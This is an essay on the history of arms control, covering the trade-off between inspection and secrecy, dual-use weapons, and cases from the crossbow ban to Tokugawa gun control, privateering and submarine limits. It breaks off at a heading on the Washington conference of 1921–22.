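In the worked example, suppose that inspections able to catch 75 percent of cheating would also teach the leader enough to gain 55 from a surprise attack. The leader gets only 50 by honouring the ban, so the challenger will not let the inspectors in, which blocks the deal. Cutting the payment to 15 would remove the leader's reason to attack, but the challenger would then need to face an 88 percent chance of detection, which requires even more intrusive inspections. The challenger therefore has reason to distrust the leader's promise to ignore what it learns, as well as its promise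 to pay.

The severity of the trade-off depends on the weapon and the state. Producing the uranium or plutonium for a bomb takes a few large plants, which inspectors can watch without seeing much else. Turning that material into a warhead is a small job that a state could do at many of its military bases, so checking a ban on it would expose far more. Secretive governments also have more to lose from inspections than open ones, whose affairs are already widely known.

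### Three tests

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted to be sure that Iraq had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American intelligence could not confirm the suspension from outside. Iraq had concealed most of its biological programme for years, and inspectors learned of it only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. The places they most needed to see included the palaces where Saddam lived and the Special Security Office, which guarded him as well as hiding weapons programmes. According to Coe and Vaynman, almost every inspection that Iraq obstructed involved such sites. Meanwhile the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

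That pattern is good evidence that Iraq feared exposure. Coe and Vaynman go further and claim that without this fear Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections. This is doubtful, because a government that hoped to restart its programmes had a reason to resist permanent monitoring. Iraq also had little reason to expect a reward for compliance from a country that was trying to remove its government.

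Their next test is the period between the world wars, when the great powers limited large warships without any inspections but never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, so ordinary espionage was enough to check compliance. Conscripts and civilian aircraft factories could switch to military use quickly, so limits on them would have needed inspectors. Britain objected to inspections because they might reveal that its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. France might then stop believing Britain's promise, made at Locarno in 1925, to help defend it against Germany. The United States worried about what Japan might learn of American defences in the Philippines.

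These documents show clearly that governments understood the trade-off, but it is less clear that inspections would have worked if governments had accepted them. Coe and Vaynman cite the Allied supervision of German disarmament after the First World War, which British and French officials thought effective. But Vaynman and Volpe, in the appendix to a later study, report that the inspectors struggled to tell military machinery from civilian machinery. Many of Germany's 7,000 factories could make both kinds of goods, and one firm produced artillery under cover of railway work. So the talks on armies and aircraft may have failed partly because no inspection would have revealed enough, whether or not governments would have accepted it.

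Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in American Cold War records as early as 1951, when the CIA warned in an estimate that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but expose more American secrets. Satellites later made it possible to count missile silos without inspectors, which helped the SALT talks succeed. Intermediate-range missiles were harder to monitor because they travelled on mobile launchers. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept such inspections either, since Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar.

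The hardest problem for the proposed Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was a Soviet plant that made both the SS-20 missile, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles had identical first stages and looked much alike from outside. As Coe and Vaynman describe in their appendix, American engineers designed a scanner for the factory gate that could measure a missile's second stage through its container. Soviet leaders also decided that their generals had exaggerated the danger of inspections. In a 1986 debate about conventional forces, the chief of the General Staff warned that inspectors would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were, but the political members of the Politburo outvoted him. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in December 1987.

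This is the most convincing of the three tests, because the states and the missiles stayed the same while the perceived danger of inspections fell. But the Soviet Union reassessed that danger under a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who may have wanted an agreement for other reasons. Coe and Vaynman also report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have accepted itself, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse. States that argue over inspections may therefore have no interest in any deal.

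The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This makes them important cases, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that spending.

### Weapons that resemble civilian technology

Nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology, and *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines when this overlap makes agreements harder. It distinguishes two properties of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications.

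*Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by a technology's physical features, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert a civilian version. A battleship doesn't look like a cargo ship, but many military drones look like commercial ones. When distinguishability is low, states need closer monitoring to detect cheating.

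*Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It depends on the range of uses and on the cost of each additional unit. When integration is high, inspectors checking one weapon will see many other things, so admitting them is more dangerous for the inspected state.

Vaynman and Volpe tested the idea on 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves since the industrial revolution. Some of the technologies changed over time, so there were 29 cases in total.

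| Military use | Integration | Cases | Examples | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Low | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970, early satellites | Reached, with various kinds of monitoring |
| Hard to distinguish | Low | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology, hypersonic vehicles | Some, with intrusive inspections or a narrow scope |
| Easy to distinguish | High | 16 | Warships, artillery, armoured vehicles | Many, with restricted inspections or none |
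| Hard to distinguish | High | 5 | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since 1970 | One, the Biological Weapons Convention |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last group a "dead zone", and they expect artificial intelligence to fall into it.

Satellites moved into that group as they developed. In the 1960s they had few uses, and American analysts thought it would be very hard to hide a bomb in orbit. By the 1970s, satellites had become useful to both armies and businesses, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for it to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections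 could reveal information too sensitive to risk disclosing. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

Civilian and military nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear sites are mostly isolated from other activities, so inspectors learn little there about the rest of a country's forces. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants, but they did not mention any wider military danger.

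The study explains variation among technologies that are all labelled "dual-use". Its main weakness is that some groups contain few cases, with only two in the most favourable group. It also relies on Vaynman and Volpe's own coding of the technologies and interpretation of the negotiations, and some of the agreements are terms that victors imposed on defeated countries. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that such cases are hard to interpret, so they treat airships, railcars and torpedoes as neutral evidence.

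They left out semiconductors, electricity and railways because states had little reason to want limits on them in the first place. These technologies would mostly belong in the dead zone, and no agreement limits them, so counting them would have made the theory look better. They did include motor vehicles, though states may have had little reason to want limits on those either. Coe and Vaynman observe that the interwar powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones, and that such a ban would have been easier to check. But the loss to the civilian economy might have been too great even if inspection had been easy.

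### Agreements with little verification

Some agreements exist with almost no verification, which seems to contradict this argument. The interwar naval treaties had no inspections, and neither did the 1967 treaty that kept nuclear weapons out of orbit. Vaynman and Volpe list eight widely used technologies, including warships, machine guns and laser weapons, that states agreed to limit, relying on their own intelligence to check compliance.

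Most of these cases are consistent with the argument of Coe and Vaynman, who expect a deal without inspections whenever intelligence is good enough, given the temptation to cheat. Intelligence was good enough to monitor battleships and probably bombs in orbit. Rules on using a weapon often require even less intelligence. The 1925 Geneva Protocol covered the use of gas in war, and a state can tell without inspectors that an enemy has gassed its troops.

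The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is harder to explain. Work on these weapons closely resembles ordinary biology, the convention provides for no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret programme. Coe and Vaynman's account implies that states would not reach a deal when neither intelligence nor inspections could verify compliance. The trade-off helps explain why the convention stayed weak. In 1991, after discovering the Soviet programme, the United States still opposed stronger monitoring, mainly to protect its own research on biological defence.

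Vaynman and Volpe count the convention as evidence for their account because it has worked badly. That is reasonable if they are predicting whether agreements are effective, but if they are predicting whether states will agree, it makes the prediction hard to refute. Downs and colleagues' distinction between deep and shallow agreements helps here. A state may sign a ban it cannot verify because it has little use for the weapon or because it intends to cheat. The bargaining account is more persuasive about when states give up weapons they want than about when they sign treaties.

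### Why agreements come when they do

Weapons and the secrets around them usually change slowly, but agreements can come suddenly after years of deadlock. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), traces much of this to domestic politics. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and asks why some allow intrusive inspections while others rely on self-reporting. She attributes the difference to political upheaval, such as a change of leader or public unrest, which makes a country's rivals less sure how it will behave.

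This uncertainty can lead to an agreement in two ways. A state that is almost certain its rival would cheat sees no point in a deal. If a political change makes it less certain, the possible benefit may justify the risk, provided that monitoring is strict. Vaynman calls this *risking*. Rivals that already expect restraint from each other may not need a written agreement. If one of them becomes unpredictable, the other may want to put the arrangement in writing, with light monitoring. She calls this *hedging*. Neither kind of agreement requires a state to believe that its rival has become trustworthy.

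The INF Treaty is Vaynman's main example of risking. In September 1987, American officials argued in front of President Reagan about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to accept limits. Soviet advisers had been studying Reagan's political troubles after the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republican losses of 1986. Vaynman suggests that these doubts probably made the treaty possible. Her other case studies include the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, the 1999 Lahore Declaration between India and Pakistan, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

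Her argument fills a gap in the earlier work, which explains more about which deals are possible than about when states will try for them. But political change can end agreements as well as start them, and Coe and Vaynman note that it led Germany and Japan to abandon the interwar naval limits. Many of the 225 agreements also required no great power to give up a weapon that might have raised its rank, since the set includes terms imposed on defeated states and measures to prevent accidental war. Vaynman assumes that both sides would benefit from restraint, so her theory cannot show whether a threat to rank would remove that benefit.

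### Does rank still get in the way?

Some governments value military superiority for its own sake. Coe and Vaynman reply that even these governments should want agreements, because they should prefer to get superiority as cheaply as possible. That may be true of the leader, but the challenger also has to consent. In 1964 the United States proposed to freeze both superpowers' missiles and bombers at their existing levels. Coe and Vaynman attribute the failure to inspections, but a footnote to their appendix adds that the freeze would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers of weapons, and that the Soviets had other objections too. Either the inspections or the numerical disadvantage could have been enough for a refusal.

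The worked example also changes if states care about rank. Suppose each side cares only about the gap between its total and its rival's. If both adopt the weapon, they are level at 42. A ban with a payment of 20 also leaves them level, at 50, so neither gains from it, and any other payment makes one of them worse off. The saving of 16 no longer helps, because equal savings don't change the gap. Real governments presumably care about both wealth and rank. The more weight they give to rank, the less room there is for a bargain, and a disruptive weapon is likely to make them think about rank.

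Payments can cause a similar problem, because the challenger may turn money or territory into military strength and weaken the position the leader wanted the ban to protect. A concession on legal rights avoids this, as when Britain accepted protection for neutral trade in 1856 in return for an end to privateering. The leader can also threaten the challenger. In the example, sanctions that left the challenger 12 worse off whenever it adopted the weapon would make it accept a ban without compensation. Scholars cited by Vaynman and Volpe describe both methods in the spread of the nuclear nonproliferation treaty, with the superpowers coercing some states while other states extracted concessions for joining.

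Watts and the bargaining theorists disagree most clearly about weapons that are disruptive but easy to monitor. Watts would expect states to resist limits on them, while Coe and Vaynman would expect a deal if the terms are good enough. The interwar limits on warships favour the bargaining account, but Vaynman and Volpe did not code how much each technology they studied threatened the military hierarchy, so we cannot tell from their results how often that account is right.

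## Crossbows and firearms: weapons that threatened a ruling class

Models of bargaining between rivals treat each state as a single player. But a weapon can leave a kingdom as strong as before and still endanger the people who run it. Even rulers at war with one another might all want to be rid of such a weapon. The usual examples are the crossbow, the early gun and poison.

### The Lateran canon

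In April 1139 the Second Lateran Council, an assembly of bishops under Pope Innocent II, issued thirty canons. Canon 29 forbids anyone to practise a "deadly and God-detested art" against Christians, on pain of anathema, which meant expulsion from the Church. The Latin terms for those who practise it are *ballistarii* and *sagittarii*. The second word means archers. Translators often take the first to mean crossbowmen, but H. J. Schroeder's 1937 version, which the Medieval Sourcebook reproduces, has "slingers". Either way, the canon covers the ordinary bow. It restricts only the use of these weapons against Christians, so armies could still make and own them and shoot at non-Christians.

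The canon gives no reason for the ban. The common explanation, given by the Catholic website uCatholic, is that a peasant who could defeat a trained knight threatened the social order. Watts reads the ban in much the same way, as do Scharre and Lamberth. The crossbow fits this explanation because a soldier could carry it loaded and needed little strength or training to use it. *The medieval crossbow as surgical instrument* (2012) puts its range at eighty yards with direct aim and two or three times that at the extreme.

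The text of the canon fits less well, because the bow was ancient and noble commanders had long relied on archers. The historian Matthew Strickland makes this point in *War and Chivalry*, quoted in a history forum discussion that Semaphore (2018) began. He adds that the crossbow was not new in 1139 either. He sees the canon as an extension of the Peace and Truce of God, the Church's long campaign to shield certain people and days from fighting. He thinks churchmen wanted to stop missile weapons from killing so many Christian warriors.

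The council's other decisions support him. Canon 14 condemns tournaments, which were a knightly sport, and denies Christian burial to anyone killed in one. Another canon punishes arson, a common tactic in private wars between princes, with a year's service in Jerusalem or Spain. These decisions suggest that the bishops wanted less fighting among Christians, including nobles. Still, many of the warriors whom canon 29 would have spared were knights, so the nobility could have benefited from it whatever the bishops intended.

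Schroeder doubted that the canon concerned war. He thought it referred to a kind of tournament in which men shot arrows and other missiles for wagers, which Pope Urban II had already condemned in 1097. If he was right, the most cited early weapons ban applied only to a sport. But he offers little evidence, and the canon condemns an art practised "against Christians", which does not describe shooting at targets. Strickland's reading fits that wording better.

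Whatever the bishops meant by the canon, armies kept using bows and crossbows. Strickland finds that commanders ignored it because the weapons were effective, and that archers and crossbowmen remained essential to the armies of England's Norman and Angevin kings. *Zakaz używania łuku i kuszy w średniowiecznej myśli Kościoła katolickiego o wojnie*, a Polish study of the ban, also finds that it had little military effect. Richard I of England, whose favourite weapon was the crossbow, died of a crossbow wound in 1199. By the thirteenth century the crossbow dominated European battlefields.

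Conrad III of Germany is the only ruler reputed to have obeyed the canon. A 1961 magazine article, quoted in the forum discussion, claims that he kept crossbows out of his armies for thirteen years while trying to persuade other rulers to do the same. The discussion also cites a military encyclopedia, but its claim about Conrad deserves caution because it also says that Magna Carta banned crossbows, when the charter ordered foreign crossbowmen out of England. If Conrad banned only crossbows, he obeyed at most half of the canon.

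Even if the canon was meant to protect knights, individual lords had reason to ignore it. Nobles as a class might have been safer without missile weapons, but a lord who gave them up alone risked losing to a neighbour who kept them, and the council threatened that neighbour only with a spiritual penalty. The weapons' effectiveness would explain the canon's failure just as well as their threat to rank would, since commanders kept both the familiar bow and the crossbow.

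### Guns in Tudor England

European rulers also restricted guns among their own subjects, and English laws explicitly distinguished people by rank. An act of 1541 allowed only people with an income of at least £100 a year to keep a handgun or a crossbow. Parliament used wealth to decide who could be trusted with a gun, but protecting the wealthy may not have been its main purpose, since in the preamble it complained of murders, robberies and the decline of longbow practice.

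The act exempted people who lived near the coast or the Scottish border, where an invasion was most likely. In 1544, when Henry VIII was at war with France and Scotland, he lifted the restrictions by proclamation. He restored them two years later. Evidently he worried more about facing a foreign army without enough gunners than about his subjects having guns.

### Perrin's account of Japan

Japan seems to be the great exception, a country whose ruling class reversed a military revolution. The best-known account in English is *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth. *A Giant Step Back* (Watt, 1979) is a review that summarises the book. Portuguese sailors brought guns to Japan in 1543, and by the 1590s the Japanese could land 40,000 gunners in Korea. But from 1603, Perrin argued, they began to give guns up. The samurai, Japan's warrior class, had spent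 their careers mastering the sword and the bow, and they resented peasants who could kill them after brief training. The government took control of gunmaking and allowed very little production. Guns fell out of use until Commodore Perry's American squadron arrived in 1853.

A text in the Nippon Foundation's online library quotes Perrin recommending Japan's experiment as a model for a world trying to control nuclear weapons. It also lists three of his reasons why Japan gave up guns: the Japanese wanted to recover a code of ethics that guns had undermined, they despised the Western culture that had brought guns, and foreigners already thought Japan too strong to invade. The third reason matters most for arms control, because it means giving up guns did not expose the country to attack.

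### What the records show

Japanese historians have rejected Perrin's account since the 1980s, as Enomoto explains in *Giving Up the Gun?* (2018). One supposed foundation of Japanese gun control is the "sword hunt" of 1588, which Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered as he unified the country after a century of civil war. The first article of his order requires villagers to give up swords, short swords, bows, spears and firearms, but the second mentions only swords and short swords. Officials mostly collected blades. A list from Kaga province, cited in *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García 2026), records 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords, 160 spears and no guns. Enomoto concludes that Hideyoshi mainly wanted to distinguish warriors from everyone else by letting only warriors carry a long and a short sword together.

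The historian David Howell agrees that the sword hunts did not extend to guns. Howell, in *Making Sense of Senseless Violence in Early Meiji Japan* (2006), adds that the authorities rarely tried to restrict gun ownership, except in the late seventeenth century and again in the 1850s and 1860s. Galindo García describes more frequent edicts, especially around Edo (now Tokyo), the capital of the Tokugawa shoguns who ruled from 1603. But he too finds that they were aimed at unlicensed guns and did not try to disarm the villages. Enomoto's figures show how many guns remained:

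| Place | Guns in villages | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of Kumamoto domain | 2,173 in 1641 | 1,630 in 1634 |
| Matsumoto domain | Over 1,000 in 1687 | 200 held by the domain's warriors |
| Shiiba mountain | 436 in 1745 | 955 households |
| Mibu domain | 158 in 1863 | 80 that the lord had to keep ready for the shogun in 1633 |

One estimate for the whole country is 150,000 to 200,000 guns. It is based on the size of the warrior class, so it may leave out many guns held by villagers.

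Villagers used guns mainly to frighten boar and deer away from crops. They needed permission, and the village enforced the rules. Enomoto describes a village that refused to let a man keep his gun for another year because his neighbours thought him selfish, and gave it to someone they trusted. Lords sometimes tolerated village guns even after a rebellion. An estimated 14,000 villagers rose against their lords in 1637 in the Amakusa uprising, one of the few serious revolts of the period. The lord of Karatsu confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, and in 1639 his successor gave them back.

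The samurai did not come to despise guns either. Eight schools of gunnery produced 72 scrolls on marksmanship between 1608 and 1621, by Galindo García's count. In 1620 the shogun Hidetada made a ritual salvo part of the New Year ceremonies. Warriors turned shooting into a martial art with its own secrets, which set them apart from farmers who shot wild boar with much the same weapon.

### Control of gunmaking

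Perrin's account of manufacture is better supported. In 1607 the shogunate made Nagahama, a town with a long gunmaking tradition, the only place allowed to make guns and gunpowder. Its gunsmiths could not travel to other provinces, share their methods or sell a gun without first reporting to Edo. The shogunate later paid them a stipend whether or not they made any guns, so that they would not need to look for unauthorised buyers.

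Even so, gun production fell later than Perrin's account implies. According to Galindo García, the rival gunmaking town of Sakai made 3,883 guns in 1653, half a century after Japan supposedly turned away from them. By about 1700 it made no more than 500 a year. Some lords also evaded the controls. *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, a heritage text from Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), recounts that the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to learn gunmaking in Kunitomo and then set up a hidden works in his territory.

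It is hard to tell how much of the decline was due to these controls and how much to the long peace. Watt objected that an oddity from a closed feudal country at peace hardly proves that people can control technology. Astroth, quoted in lupusyonderboy's *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, gives the controls more credit, arguing that once the lords could not get guns, the shogunate had no need to make them for itself. The two explanations overlap, because a shogun who limited his rivals' weapons also made war less likely.

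### Why control lasted

The most important condition was a single authority that could punish anyone who broke the rules. The Tokugawa had defeated their last domestic rivals by 1615. From 1635 they required each lord to spend part of his time in Edo and to keep his wife and heir there, in effect as hostages. The travel and the second household also used up money that he might have spent on soldiers. Guards at checkpoints on the main roads looked for guns being taken into Edo. The shogunate also confined foreign trade to a few ports, which made it difficult to import weapons.

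These measures worked only because no foreign power was threatening Japan. After the failed invasions of Korea in the 1590s, Japan fought no foreign war until the nineteenth century. The Japanese knew of the flintlock, a more advanced gun, by 1643. They never adopted it widely, and they had little reason to, since they faced no enemy who used it.

That changed quickly after Perry arrived. According to Hoya, a historian at the University of Tokyo, the shogunate planned in 1855 to make 10,000 guns, and contractors had produced 8,000 of them by 1861. The domains rearmed too. Satsuma, a powerful domain in the south-west, bought about 6,600 guns through the port of Nagasaki in 1867 and 1868. The shogunate needed armed lords to resist the foreigners, but it could no longer be sure of controlling them. In 1868 Satsuma and its allies overthrew it.

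Scharre and Lamberth's estimate that Japan restricted firearms for about 250 years is therefore reasonable if it refers to the control of lords and gunsmiths, but there was no general disarmament in that period.

### Rulers, subjects and rival states

A ruler can disarm his own subjects without their consent, whereas limits between states are hard to get because they require it. Under an ordinance of 1610, the shogunate could destroy a whole village if its people used bows, spears or guns in a dispute over land or water. No great power can safely treat another that way. The English statutes and the Japanese village controls are therefore poor evidence about arms control between states, however well they worked.

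The shogun's control over the lords is a closer comparison because it resembles a dominant state limiting the weapons of weaker ones. Lords had their own territories and soldiers, and several had fought against the Tokugawa in 1600. The shogunate did not try to disarm them completely, and it often overlooked breaches as long as a lord kept up the appearance of obedience. The case suggests that an overwhelmingly strong leader can preserve its rank for a long time by limiting others' weapons, at least while no outsider is arming them. It is much weaker evidence about whether two equals would agree to limit each other.

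Japan also saw some mutual restraint. Enomoto describes an informal understanding that lords would not fire on protesting villagers and villagers would not shoot at their lords. Howell finds that protesters deliberately carried sickles, hoes and other farm tools, and used any guns they brought mostly for signaling. In the mid-eighteenth century, the shogunate generally forbade lords to use guns against an uprising unless the villagers had used them too. Both sides owned guns, and each could tell at once if the other broke the rule. The arrangement closely resembled a rule between states limiting a weapon's use, except that lords and villagers both had a stronger authority above them.

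### Poison, the weapon of the weak

The ban on poison is a better test of whether ruling classes can restrain one another, because it applied between enemies who had no common ruler. The political scientist Richard Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), argues that the ban helped protect social rank, since a servant or a wife could kill a king with poison without strength, wealth or training in arms. Men who owed their position to skill in open combat had good reason to call it a coward's weapon. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius had similarly suggested in 1625 that the rule probably began with kings, who are better protected than other people against ordinary weapons but more exposed to poison.

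Grotius's explanation is narrower than Price's, since a king might fear for his life without caring about the standing of nobles in general. Neither explanation covers every early ban. The ancient Indian *Laws of Manu* forbid a king to fight with concealed, barbed, poisoned or flaming weapons. Barbed and flaming arrows are not especially weapons of the weak, so objections to cruelty and treachery probably explain much of that list. Price explains why poison carried a special disgrace more convincingly than he explains how the rule against it began.

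Rival states did agree to restrict poison. In 1675 France and the Holy Roman Empire, which were at war, agreed at Strasbourg not to use poisoned bullets, and the Hague regulations of 1899 prohibited poison in war altogether. Rulers lost little military strength by agreeing, because poison seldom decided a battle, and they gained some protection from assassins. Giving up the crossbow was riskier, because a ruler could expect to face it in the next siege.

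## Privateers and submarines: Britain's attempts to outlaw threats to its naval supremacy

Privateers and submarines mainly endangered Britain, because they gave weaker navies a cheap way to attack its trade. Poison, by contrast, had endangered every king, so even kings at war with each other could condemn it. Britain got most maritime states to renounce privateering in 1856. It supported a ban on submarines at five conferences between 1899 and 1936 but never secured one.

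### The Declaration of Paris

Privateers raided enemy merchant ships under a government licence called a letter of marque. On 16 April 1856, seven European powers that had met in Paris to end the Crimean War signed a short declaration on war at sea. ICRC's *Declaration Respecting Maritime Law* reproduces its four rules, which in plain terms are:

1. Privateering is abolished.
2. An enemy's goods are safe on a neutral ship, unless they are contraband.
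3. Neutral goods are safe on an enemy's ship, unless they are contraband.
4. A blockade is binding only if the blockading force is strong enough to close off the coast.

Contraband meant war supplies such as munitions, though the text didn't define it. The rules applied only between states that joined.

Britain's concession was to accept the second rule. Britain had long claimed the right to stop neutral ships and seize any enemy cargo on board. France spared enemy goods on neutral ships but confiscated neutral goods on enemy ones. When the two countries went to war with Russia as allies in 1854, their fleets could not work together under contradictory rules, so each government waived its own claim for the duration of the war. The declaration made both waivers permanent.

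British politicians disagreed about how much this harmed Britain. In the House of Lords debate recorded in Hansard's *International Maritime Law*, Lord Colchester argued that the right was essential to a country that depended on naval superiority. Lord Hardwicke calculated that Britain had paid Russia about £17 million for goods during the war because the navy no longer stopped them. The foreign secretary, Lord Clarendon, who had signed the declaration, answered that Britain was the only power still upholding the right and could not go back to it without risking war with neutrals such as the United States, whose merchant shipping had grown from about 1 million tons in 1812 to 5.3 million. He called the abolition of privateering "more than an equivalent" for what Britain had given up. Most British trade still travelled under sail, and even a small steam-powered privateer could now catch a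 sailing ship.

Clarendon was defending his own signature, so he had reason to make the concession sound small. Five days before the signing, he admitted in a private letter to the French negotiator that all the English lawyers opposed making the principle permanent. But if he was right that Britain could no longer enforce its claim, then Britain gave up something it was about to lose anyway in exchange for the ban.

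### The American refusal

The ban on privateering was aimed mainly at the United States, according to the historian Jan Martin Lemnitzer's *Power, Law and the End of Privateering* (2014). Hattendorf's review of the book, also titled *Power, Law, and the End of Privateering* (2015), sets out the reasoning. Britain and the United States had the world's two largest merchant fleets, and war between them was a real danger. The American navy was small and weak, so the country's main weapon was its merchant ships, which it could quickly turn into privateers to attack British trade.

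Lemnitzer's chapter *‘Catching Brother Jonathan in the Trap which He Laid for Us’* (Brother Jonathan was a nickname for the United States) describes how the bargain arose. The United States had been using neutral rights to try to divide Britain from France. In 1856, when war seemed close, the British government considered granting those rights permanently if the Americans would accept a ban on privateers. It told the French, who proposed a treaty open to every state. The aim was to isolate the United States and then force it to agree.

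The United States had wanted protection for neutral trade since its founding, so the offer had some appeal. But a country that gave up privateers would still face the Royal Navy, which could go on capturing enemy merchant ships. In July 1856 Secretary of State William Marcy proposed the Marcy amendment, under which the United States would give up privateering if all states made private merchant ships immune from capture in wartime, whatever their flag. This would have protected merchant ships from navies as well as privateers, and Britain would have lost one of the main uses of its fleet.

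In terms of the earlier bargaining example, the challenger set a condition that the leader would not accept. Even so, merchants in the city-state of Bremen campaigned for Marcy's idea so effectively that, by Hattendorf's account, they nearly isolated Britain. Lemnitzer notes that the amendment remained official American policy until the Hague conference of 1907.

Britain also could do little to punish the United States for refusing to join the declaration. Lord Harrowby told the House of Lords that the Americans could not claim its protection if they stayed outside it. Hardwicke noticed that this conflicted with Clarendon's argument that the United States was too strong to tolerate the old British practice. If Clarendon was right, American traders could expect much of the benefit of the second rule even if their government gave up nothing.

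### How well the ban held

Nearly all the other maritime states joined, and lagen.nu's *Paris Declaration, 1856* now lists 65 parties. Most of them had largely forgotten privateering as a weapon, so they gave up little. By Downs and colleagues' standard of depth, the agreement was shallow for nearly every state except the one that refused it.

Even so, the ban made privateering very hard for states that had not joined it. A privateer made money by selling the ships and cargoes it captured, and it needed a port to do so. Lemnitzer argues in *'That Moral League of Nations against the United States'* (2013) that the declaration closed most of the world's ports to privateers and so ended the practice. The American government had last commissioned privateers in the War of 1812, as the historian Crawford records, and it never did so again.

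The American Civil War tested the ban within five years. The Confederacy, which had few warships, issued letters of marque against Northern shipping. The United States then offered to join the declaration it had opposed for years. It withdrew the offer when it became clear that Britain and France would not attack Southern privateers on its behalf.

Governments also found ways around the ban. At the start of its war with France in 1870, Prussia decreed a volunteer naval force of private ships and promised them between 15,000 and 50,000 thalers for each enemy vessel they sank, depending on its size. The highest legal authorities held that this did not violate the declaration, but a speaker in an 1878 Commons debate, reported in Hansard, thought it left the ban with almost no value. The Hague conference of 1907 tried to close the gap by requiring converted merchant ships to have a commissioned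 commander and a crew under naval discipline, but any state could still use such ships to attack enemy trade.

Prussia challenged the declaration more directly when its prime minister, Otto von Bismarck, accused France of breaking the rules on blockade. Lemnitzer's chapter *'Announcing Our Withdrawal from the Declaration'* calls this the first serious challenge by a great power. Bismarck argued that an enemy's violation of the law justified unrestricted attacks on its trade. According to Hattendorf, Germany used the same reasoning to justify its submarine warfare in the First World War.

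Some British politicians continued to think Britain had made a bad bargain. According to Hansard, the MP Percy Wyndham proposed a motion in 1877, stressing that Spain and the United States had stayed out and that the declaration's value depended on general assent. Britain nevertheless kept to the declaration. The ban was a clear success against licensed private raiders but did little to stop navies from attacking trade.

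### Submarines at The Hague, 1899

Russia first proposed outlawing the submarine, in its invitation to the 1899 peace conference at The Hague. Mallison suggests in *Studies in the Law of Naval Warfare* that the tsar was partly trying to make up for Russia's inferior military technology. Submarines were then short-ranged and almost untried, and delegates thought of them mainly as coastal defences.

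Britain favoured a ban on submarines if the other great powers agreed. Germany, which was building a large surface fleet, favoured one if the decision was unanimous, as did Italy and Japan. France called the submarine an essentially defensive weapon that no country should lose. The Dutch delegate called it the weapon of the weak, and the delegate of Sweden-Norway agreed. The Austro-Hungarian delegate, whose country had no submarines, thought they could be very useful for protecting ports.

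John Hay, the American secretary of state, had instructed his delegates not to support such projects. He doubted that the United States should restrain its inventors from devising means of defence, and added that a single powerful country could make an agreement worthless by staying out. When the conference voted, ten states supported a ban with conditions, nine opposed it, and three, including Russia, abstained. Five of the ten supporters had made unanimity their condition, so the proposal failed.

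### Why a submarine could not obey the rules

Under the customary law of war at sea, a warship could attack an enemy warship without warning. With a merchant ship, it had to order the ship to stop, search it for contraband and, before sinking it, get the crew to safety.

A surface warship could do this at little risk, but a submarine relied on staying hidden. To stop a merchant ship it had to surface, where one well-aimed shot or a collision could sink it. It had too few men to sail a captured ship home, and no room for the people it would have to rescue if it sank the ship instead. Scharre and Lamberth recount that German submarines nonetheless followed the rules in the first months of the First World War, when they attacked few merchant ships.

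Britain helped make this restraint unworkable. It had begun arming merchant ships in 1913 and publicly described the guns as purely defensive, but it secretly ordered captains to fire on a submarine that was plainly pursuing them, even if the submarine had not yet done anything hostile. It also instructed captains to ram submarines. Charles Fryatt, captain of the unarmed steamer *Brussels*, tried to ram a submarine that had ordered him to surrender. Germany later captured him and executed him as an unlawful fighter.

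In February 1915, Germany retaliated against the British blockade by declaring the waters around the British Isles a war zone in which its submarines could sink merchant ships without warning. The United States proposed that both sides use submarines against merchant ships only to stop and search them. Germany agreed, but Britain refused. That May, a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people, 128 of them American. Germany alternated between attack and restraint for nearly two years, largely because of American protests. In January 1917, it adopted unrestricted submarine warfare, under which its submarines would sink merchant ships without warning or provision for the people aboard. The United States entered the war in April.

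According to British figures, submarines sank over 12 million tons of merchant shipping in the war and killed 20,000 noncombatants. Germany had used 375 submarines and lost 203 of them, and had come close to defeating Britain.

Britain also tried early in the war to treat submarine crews as unlawful fighters. It held 39 captured Germans apart from other prisoners, some in solitary confinement. Germany put the same number of British officers in solitary confinement, and Britain gave up the policy. After the war, the victors imposed peace treaties that banned Germany, Austria, Hungary, Bulgaria and Turkey from building or buying any submarine, even a commercial one. Britain agreed in 1935 to drop the ban on Germany.

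### Washington, 1921–22

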